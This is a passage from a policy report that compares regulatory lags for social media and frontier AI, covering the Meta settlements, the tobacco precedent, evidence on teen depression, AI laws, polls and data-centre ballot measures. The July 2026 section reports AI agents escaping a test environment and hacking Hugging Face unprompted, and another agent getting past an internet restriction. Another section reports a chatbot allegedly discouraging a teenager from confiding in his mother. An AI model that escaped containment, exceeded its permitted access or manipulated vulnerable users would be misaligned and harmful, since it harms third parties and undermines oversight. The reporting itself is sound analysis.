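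An appeals court may reject the distinction between design and content. An endless feed is hard to leave only if it contains something the user wants to see, so a jury cannot easily judge the feed separately from the posts. But a company chooses to send notifications during school hours, regardless of their content.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect children from sexual predators. This case was separate from the Cambridge Analytica one. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Meta is contesting both awards.

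The states' own trial opened in Oakland, California, that month and lasted only days. On 26 August Meta settled with every state except New Mexico and Florida. It will pay over ten years, at an annual cost of less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that the states will receive 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum. Teenagers will face a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and stricter age checks. An independent auditor will review how well the measures work.

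Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, complained that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he compared the time limit to letting children have two hours of cigarettes a day. But he praised the age checks because they come with targets and outside testing.

Companies then settled most of the other test cases before any jury heard them. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled the second Los Angeles case on 2 November, two days before opening statements. TikTok, YouTube and Meta had already done so. The first school district due to go to trial also settled with all four companies, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. By early November, Kaley's was still the only one of the thousands of personal injury claims that a jury had decided.

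### What the lawyers took from tobacco

The litigation follows a model that American states developed against cigarette companies. By 1950 British and American researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in late 1953 others reported that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. That December the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing that there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising more research. For the next four decades the companies paid for studies and insisted that the question was open. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product."

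Smokers sued tobacco companies from 1954, but the companies almost always won, usually by arguing that smokers had chosen to smoke. This defence began to fail in 1994. A paralegal leaked thousands of pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo in which its chief lawyer called nicotine addictive. That year Mississippi also sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The usual defence did not apply because the state was claiming its own losses, not those of people who had chosen to smoke.

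Other states followed, and in November 1998 the companies settled with 46 of them for about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement barred the companies from advertising on billboards or with cartoon characters and required them to publish their internal documents. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, although higher taxes and anti-smoking campaigns probably explain part of the fall.

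The lawyers suing Meta also relied on states as plaintiffs and on internal documents. One document in Kaley's trial read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another, made public in court filings in November 2025, described a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project, and an employee compared this to tobacco companies hiding what they knew. Meta said the study was flawed because participants expected to feel better. This is a real weakness of most such experiments, but a company that wanted to know the answer could have run a better study.

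Meta's settlement did less to inform the public than the tobacco settlement had. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media said she would have preferred the trial to continue so that people could hear what Meta knew (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Zuckerberg had not yet testified when the trial ended.

### Speech and causation

The comparison with tobacco fails most clearly on speech. A government can restrict cigarettes without restricting speech, but a social media feed consists of other people's words and pictures. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The majority objected that the studies behind the law showed only a correlation, and a small one. In 2024 the court also treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. NetChoice, a trade group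 whose members include Meta and Google, has used free-speech arguments to block several state laws on children and social media.

A settlement avoids most of these problems because a company can agree to terms that a legislature could not impose. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson it was unclear whether even users whose speech the deal restricts could challenge it. She also expects the age checks to require much more surveillance of everyone, including adults, and worries that officials could use the limits on sexual content to hide information about reproductive health or LGBTQ+ identity.

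The evidence of harm is also far weaker than it was for tobacco. In 1964, the US Surgeon General estimated that heavy smokers were at least 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Lung cancer was rare among people who had never smoked, so there were few rival explanations. Depression is common, has many causes and existed long before social media, so it is harder to link to social media use.

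### How large the effects are

Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression among teenagers since about 2012. His critics include Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists in Britain. They accept that many teenagers are unhappy, and some have found evidence of harm themselves, but they doubt that social media explains most of the increase.

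In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed three surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, for example by choosing different well-being questions or control variables. To avoid picking a convenient one, Orben and Przybylski ran every analysis they considered reasonable and took the typical result. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Its link with lower well-being was slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

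Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this analysis combined social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at 0.15 to 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of differences it explains, which here is 2% to 4%, at least five times the figure in the 2019 study. In the British data that Haidt cites, girls who used social media for five or more hours a day were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who did not use it.

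The two sides disagree more about what causes the correlation than about the numbers. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, argued that young people who already have mental health problems tend to use social media more, or differently. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish this from harm that the platforms cause.

Some study designs can test whether social media use causes changes in mental health. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges where it had arrived with changes at colleges that did not have it yet. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. In another experiment, researchers paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election.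 Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had included experiments lasting a few days or less, and that people may feel worse in the first days after giving up a habit.

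Effects of this size are too small to explain the whole trend. In 2011, about one in eight American girls aged 12 to 17 had suffered a major depressive episode in the previous year. By 2020, about one in four had. If symptoms follow a bell curve, average symptoms would have to rise by about half a standard deviation to produce this increase, which is more than five times the largest effect in these studies.

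Haidt's best reply is that experiments in which individuals quit social media can't show what would happen if a whole group quit. A girl who quits Instagram by herself loses touch with friends who stay, but if her whole class quit, they would see each other in person. The college study partly captures this group effect because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, but it studied older students and an early version of the site that had little in common with today's feeds. Most of the experiments also studied adults. A national ban would be a much better test, which is one reason it matters that most Australian children are still on social media despite the ban there.

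A 2022 study by Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues followed more than 17,000 young people in Britain. Heavier use predicted lower satisfaction with life a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19, but not at most other ages. This makes a general verdict harder, because an average over all teenagers could hide serious harm to a few. The evidence as a whole suggests that social media makes some children's lives worse, particularly those of young girls who use it heavily, but it doesn't show that social media caused most of the rise in depression.

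### Earlier panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben describes how adults' worries about children and media recur with new technologies. In 1941, for example, a researcher claimed that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In Orben's account, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start again with basic questions about hours of use. By the time they have good evidence, the public is worrying about something newer, as it now is about AI chatbots.

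Alarm can produce reform even when the evidence is bad. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate hearing that comic books led children into crime. Publishers responded with a strict code that banned most horror comics. Decades later, the historian Carol Tilley found that Wertham had altered and exaggerated his cases. From the outside, the episode looked much like the stage model, because companies denied a harm, parents got angry and reform followed.

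But earlier panics are weak evidence that social media is safe. Unlike a radio drama, social media is available on a phone in bed and adjusts to what holds each child's attention. The list of panics also has the opposite fault from Wilson's list of dangerous products, because it leaves out alarms that proved justified, such as parents' fears about lead paint. Orben's account is more useful for explaining why researchers answer these questions too late to help anyone decide.

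### Why Congress did less

In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill that included the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House of Representatives never voted on it. Some Republicans there feared that regulators would use it to censor conservatives, and some Democrats feared that regulators would use it to censor gay and transgender teenagers. The technology companies lobbied hard, and members also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. When Meta settled in August 2026, campaigners were still asking Congress to impose the same protections on every platform.

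This is consistent with Kingdon's theory, because the House leadership did not support the bill and the political stream was therefore missing in one chamber. But the case also shows that a large majority and years of public concern can achieve little when a second chamber has to agree. Australia's government needed only the opposition's support to pass its ban within days. Australia also has no equivalent of the First Amendment, although its constitution gives some protection to political communication.

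State attorneys general sued under their states' existing consumer protection statutes, just as Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under a law from 1938. A private plaintiff needs only a lawyer willing to take the risk and a jury. Litigation also moved faster than Congress on tobacco. The Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill in June 1998, five months before the tobacco companies settled with the states, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009.

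### The five dates

| Date | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | March 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics | March 2011, the same warning | March 2011, the same warning |
| First official dismissal or clearance | None clear: Meta disputed the harm, but officials mostly did not | February 2019, the chief medical officers find too little evidence to set limits on screen time, though they advise caution | None clear |
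| Public trigger | September 2021, the Facebook Files | January 2019, Molly Russell's father speaks to the BBC | May 2024, News Corp's campaign |
| First binding rule | None for all platforms: the settlement of 26 August 2026 binds only Meta | October 2023, the Online Safety Act | November 2024, the ban on accounts for under-16s |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | None known | None known | Uncertain: use fell by 4.4 percentage points in three months |

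The warning lag, counted from 2011, is about twelve and a half years in Britain and nearly fourteen in Australia. The United States still had no federal rule when Meta settled, more than fifteen years after the warning. The 2011 warning had so little evidence behind it that a later starting date would be just as reasonable. Counting from the Facebook Files instead would cut Britain's lag to about two years. The trigger lag is four years and nine months in Britain and six months in Australia. In the United States it is nearly five years if the settlement counts as a rule.

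## Advanced AI from 2022 to December 2026

Legislators began working on laws for advanced AI much sooner after the first prominent warnings than they had for social media. The European Union passed a law in 2024, before any serious accident. The United States moved away from regulation in 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). By then an American company's models had hacked another company without anyone telling them to, and voters in dozens of towns had rejected the data centres that AI runs on. Americans are plainly unhappy about AI, but much of their unhappiness is about electricity, water, jobs and children. The fear that people will lose control of the technology is widespread in polls but harder to find in how people voted.

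### Warnings from the builders

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's newest model for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

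On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, signed it. Nobody who sold leaded petrol or CFCs had done anything like this, and the stage model begins with the opposite, literal denial. Kahn and Forlini (2026) note in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that many people took such warnings for marketing, since a dangerous product sounds powerful.

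Signing a warning also commits a company to very little. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. In Cohen's terms, his position was closest to implicatory denial, because he accepted that the danger might be real but rejected this remedy.

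The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to govern particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these with self-regulation in late 2023, partly to protect European start-ups, but largely failed. The Act became law on 13 June 2024. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. As with Kefauver's drug bill, legislators adapted an existing proposal to address a new concern.

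### The American turn in 2025

President Biden ordered frontier developers in October 2023 to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His advisers doubted the warnings about AI, and some questioned the motives behind them. According to Kahn and Forlini, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Sacks argued that big laboratories wanted rules too complicated for start-ups to follow. That does happen in other industries, but a laboratory's motives don't determine whether the danger is real.

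In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The proposal prompted Darrell West to predict a backlash, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

States continued to pass AI laws. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which drops the liability provisions of SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars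 companies from offering AI as a therapist. National Law Review expects state laws like these, along with those of Colorado and Texas, to remain in effect the American standard.

### Chatbots and minors

Illinois was reacting to a harm that few people had discussed in 2023. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. In their complaint, they quote exchanges in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

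OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards. This is interpretive denial, though a court may agree with some of it. A teenager already in despair is more likely to confide in a chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much harm the chatbot caused. Surveys of social media are hard to interpret for the same reason. But the evidence in these cases is more direct than it was for Instagram, where nobody can reconstruct what an endless feed did to a particular child. Here a jury can read a transcript of what the chatbot told the child.

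California quickly adopted the first binding rule, SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Families can sue over violations. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that he thought might amount to a ban on the products for minors. In November, Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to under-18s. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families.

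### The July 2026 incident

The Trump administration had begun to change its approach before anything went wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Mythos, a model whose skill at hacking alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. Kahn and Forlini report that Trump issued an executive order in early June inviting laboratories to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. But later that week the government put temporary export controls on two Anthropic models, after Amazon found a way round the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, including its own staff, for about two weeks. OpenAI said that the government had also asked it to hold back a model. Companies therefore faced something like a licensing system, although no statute established one and the White House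 denied that one existed.

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. No human had directed them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

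Some AI security experts had thought that only a real accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act. Kahn and Forlini did not say whether this was that accident, but experts told them it could be. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge thought it might not lead to regulation on its own, but noted that it came only months after Mythos had frightened the same officials. It met Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it was sudden, it did real harm to an identifiable victim, and the public learned of it within days of officials learning of it. However, the victim was a software company, and nobody was hurt.

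People did not agree on how to respond to the incident either. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and incident disclosure. Wallich pointed out that most AI regulation covers products on sale, not models that a company is still using internally. When staff at Hugging Face needed to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused to help because the work looked like hacking, so the staff used an openly available Chinese model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted more models without such restrictions. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead.

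### Pauses, an accord and European delay

The companies acted before Congress did. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October.

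This is roughly what the 2023 open letter had requested. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and had strong commercial reasons to keep any pause short.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A day earlier, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) had reported that Congress was unlikely to do anything about AI before the election, except perhaps pass a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

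On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models, whose duties under the AI Act had applied for a year. Six days earlier, another European law had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Officials had proposed the delay in 2025 because technical standards were late and companies complained of the burden. The attack on Hugging Face did not influence the timing of the new power or the postponement, so neither is evidence of how Europe responds to a warning shot.

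### How many people are angry, and about what

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys, all using random samples of adults. He left out polls of volunteers, which can be badly biased. These four show how much depends on the wording:

| Survey | Dates (2026) | Adults | Choice offered | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
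| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited, with a middle answer | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good, with a middle answer | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, questioned 1,320 adults in June and July and also found more people negative than positive. The Ipsos result, which Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) also reports, appears to show a fairly even split, while Pew's appears to show almost no enthusiasts. Much of the difference comes from the middle answer, which 37% of Pew's respondents chose. Strong feelings in the Ipsos survey were mostly negative, with 17% calling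 AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% calling it "extremely good".

Pessimism about AI has grown less steadily than people often claim. In *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, a compilation from May 2026, Alberto writes that it has grown since about 2021 without reversing. Pew's figures fit that description, with the concerned share rising from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, although the 2021 question described AI differently. But Semafor reports that attitudes in the Gallup and Bentley series improved for two years before the share who expected more harm than good jumped from 31% to nearly four in ten.

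Four of Roser's five surveys were finished before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Americans had therefore come to view AI more negatively before the most obvious warning shot, and those four surveys cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Few polls measure anger itself, but a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 found that 31% felt angry about AI, up nine points in a year. The share who felt excited had dropped to 22%, though AI use in this group hadn't fallen. Jobs are a common worry at all ages. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

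Americans express fear of losing control of AI when pollsters ask about it. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser interprets this as 73% of Americans believing that AI might threaten humanity's survival. That interpretation is generous, because Quinnipiac named the danger and asked people to grade their concern, and "somewhat" is an easy answer to give in a telephone interview. The poll shows that most Americans do not find the idea absurd, but not how this fear ranks against other concerns, such as the price of electricity.

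### Data centres

Opposition to data centres grew much faster than concern about AI. Alberto cites Change Research polls of registered voters in which support for building data centres locally fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26% to 65%. In a Gallup poll of 1,000 adults released in May, 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area, a larger share than opposed a nuclear power station.

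The reasons people give are mostly local. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, respondents explained their opposition to data centers in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, often as a worry about water. Another 15% mentioned noise and other nuisances, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers, and fear of losing control of AI can account for only part of that share.

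Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin (*Voters fiercely reject data centers*) that data centres represent both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. He may be right, since people often give a practical reason for objecting to something they dislike on other grounds. But a town that stops a data centre protects its own water and electricity supply without making AI models any safer, since the developer can build elsewhere.

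Local ballot measures on data centers took several forms in 2026. One of the first, in a Wisconsin city in April, added hurdles to development (Krawczyk, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*). In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, was on course to pass California's first data center ban (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Another 41 measures were on local ballots in ten states on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections.

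The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 restrictive measures, including five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures that favoured the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review procedure for large projects. (Early press counts differ slightly. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* had 45 measures, 20 of them in Ohio.)

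The score overstates the effect. Nine of the 40 results were on non-binding measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* adds that many of the binding ones apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of power, and that state law often protects projects already approved. Existing data centres may gain value because they will face less competition. The towns were also not a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so the votes took place largely where opponents had already organised.

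Still, 46 of the 47 data center measures that voters decided in 2026 by mid-November went against the industry (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), with four more due in December. Spending made little visible difference, even though companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance quoted in Mother Jones.

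### The November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 3 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two House races in Louisiana were going to a runoff on 12 December, and Republicans were favoured to win both.

Estimates of how much AI affected the result depend on how pollsters asked. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. But in a post-election survey by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

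Both results can be true because the two questions measure different things. A voter asked to rate one issue can call it major and say the same of others, but a voter who must name what drove their decision will usually pick the cost of living. Cygnal's question is the better guide to what wins elections. CBS News (2026) describes the vote as a referendum on Trump, with the economy, tariffs and the war with Iran all counting against him. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters seem willing to support rules on AI, even though they would not have switched parties to get them.

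Candidates behaved as though data centres mattered to voters. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who in 2025 had wanted his state to be the "epicenter" of AI development, announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost. Political groups funded by the industry spent heavily for little result, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In the August survey reported by Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, and dislike of Trump, who championed data centres, could explain both the opposition and the voting plans.

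### What the new Congress can pass

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 and will not lack proposals. A survey of them by a law firm, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), includes three bills aimed at losing control of AI:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".
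- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown in certain catastrophes.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

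Wiener, whose SB 1047 failed in 2024, will be in the House to vote on them. So in Kingdon's terms, the policy stream has plenty of proposals, but the political stream is a harder problem. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need at least 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" a Democratic Congress sent him, but has since suggested that he might cooperate on health care.

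Democrats are also divided. Some want binding technical standards, and others want the government to charter AI companies as it does banks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in place and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She might go ahead without Obernolte, and the bill could then lose its Republican votes. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special panel on AI that would take work from their own committees. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that the party's first planned votes are about health care.

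The parties are cooperating to some extent. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus led by members of both parties. On 9 November the outgoing Republican-majority Senate voted 73 to 25, a large enough majority to survive a veto, to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Voters can see this problem in their monthly bills. National Law Review expects hearings and narrow measures first. It thinks comprehensive legislation may have to wait for "a major AI incident", which implies that it does not count the attack on Hugging Face as one.

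States could move sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

### The five dates

| Date | Frontier AI (United States) | Frontier AI (European Union) | Chatbots and minors (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 22 March 2023, the open letter | 22 March 2023, the same letter | October 2024, Setzer's mother sues Character.AI |
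| First official dismissal or clearance | 29 September 2024, Newsom vetoes SB 1047; federal dismissal follows on 20 January 2025 | None clear | None clear |
| Public trigger | Uncertain: 21 July 2026, OpenAI admits its models' role in the Hugging Face attack, is the best candidate | None before the law | August 2025, the Raine family sues OpenAI |
| First binding rule | Not yet reached federally; 29 September 2025, California's SB 53 | 13 June 2024, the AI Act | 13 October 2025, SB 243 |
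| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | Not yet reached | Not yet reached | None known |

The warning lag for frontier AI is just under fifteen months in the European Union. In the United States, it is two and a half years if measured to California's SB 53, and already more than three years and eight months at the federal level, where no such law exists yet. This report did not count state laws on steamboats and leaded petrol as first binding rules, because each covered a small part of the harm. It is less clear whether to exclude SB 53, since most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California. The report does not treat Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that machines might one day take control as the first warning, because nobody then knew how to build the machines he was writing about. Counting from his suggestion would add seven decades to each lag.

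The European Union has no trigger lag because its law came before any trigger. The US federal trigger lag had reached four and a half months by early December 2026. For chatbots in California, the warning lag is about a year and the trigger lag is under two months, though legislators had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, well before the Raine family sued.

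## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The European Union passed its AI Act within fifteen months of the first prominent warning about frontier AI. Of the seven historical harms, only thalidomide led to a law that quickly. The median delay before a binding rule was about thirteen years from a credible warning and about four years from the public trigger. The delays varied too widely for these medians to predict any single case well. Few of the cases went through denial, anger and reform in that order.

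### Dates and lags

Lags are in years.

| Case | First warning | First official dismissal | Public trigger | First binding rule | Reform that cut the harm | Warning lag | Trigger lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London's smog | Dec 1930 | Jan 1953 | Dec 1952 | July 1956 | Uncertain | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| Minamata | Nov 1956 | Sept 1957 | Jan 1965 | Dec 1970 | None | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| Lead in petrol, US | Oct 1924 | Oct 1924 | Oct 1924 | Dec 1973 | Mid-1970s | 49.1 | 49.1 |
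| Thalidomide, US | Nov 1961 | None | July 1962 | Oct 1962 | None | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Thalidomide, Britain | Nov 1961 | None | Dec 1961 | Oct 1968 | None | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Nov 1961 | None | Nov 1961 | June 1964 | None | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| CFCs | June 1974 | About 1981 | Autumn 1974 | Sept 1987 | 1990–92 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Nuclear power, US | Oct 1975 | 1977–79 | Mar 1979 | Aug 1980 | Uncertain | 4.8 | 1.4 |
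| Nuclear power, Japan | July 2002 | Aug 2002 | Mar 2011 | July 2013 | Uncertain | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Apr 1986 | Oct 2010 | Mar 2011 | Apr 2002 | None | 16.0 | Law came first |
| Social media, US | Mar 2011 | None clear | Sept 2021 | None | None known | Over 15 | Over 5 |
| Social media, Britain | Mar 2011 | Feb 2019 | Jan 2019 | Oct 2023 | None known | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Australia | Mar 2011 | None clear | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | Uncertain | 13.7 | 0.5 |
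| **Median** | | | | | | **13.2** | **4.2** |

The warning lag ranges from eleven months to 49 years, and the trigger lag from three months to 49 years. Thalidomide, nuclear power and social media each count three times in the medians because each covers three countries. If each case counts only once, at its middle value, the medians change only slightly, to 13.7 and 4.8 years.

The choice of trigger matters more. The Bayway deaths had little to do with the 1973 lead rule. If we exclude lead for that reason and measure the CFC lag from the discovery of the ozone hole, the median trigger lag for the remaining six cases falls to about three years.

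There is good evidence that a law reduced the harm only in the cases of lead and CFCs. Companies withdrew thalidomide before the law changed, Chisso for commercial reasons ended the process that had poisoned Minamata, and Germany's reactor closures increased air pollution. Measuring how long governments took to adopt their first binding rule therefore makes them look more effective than they were.

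### Which cases follow the order

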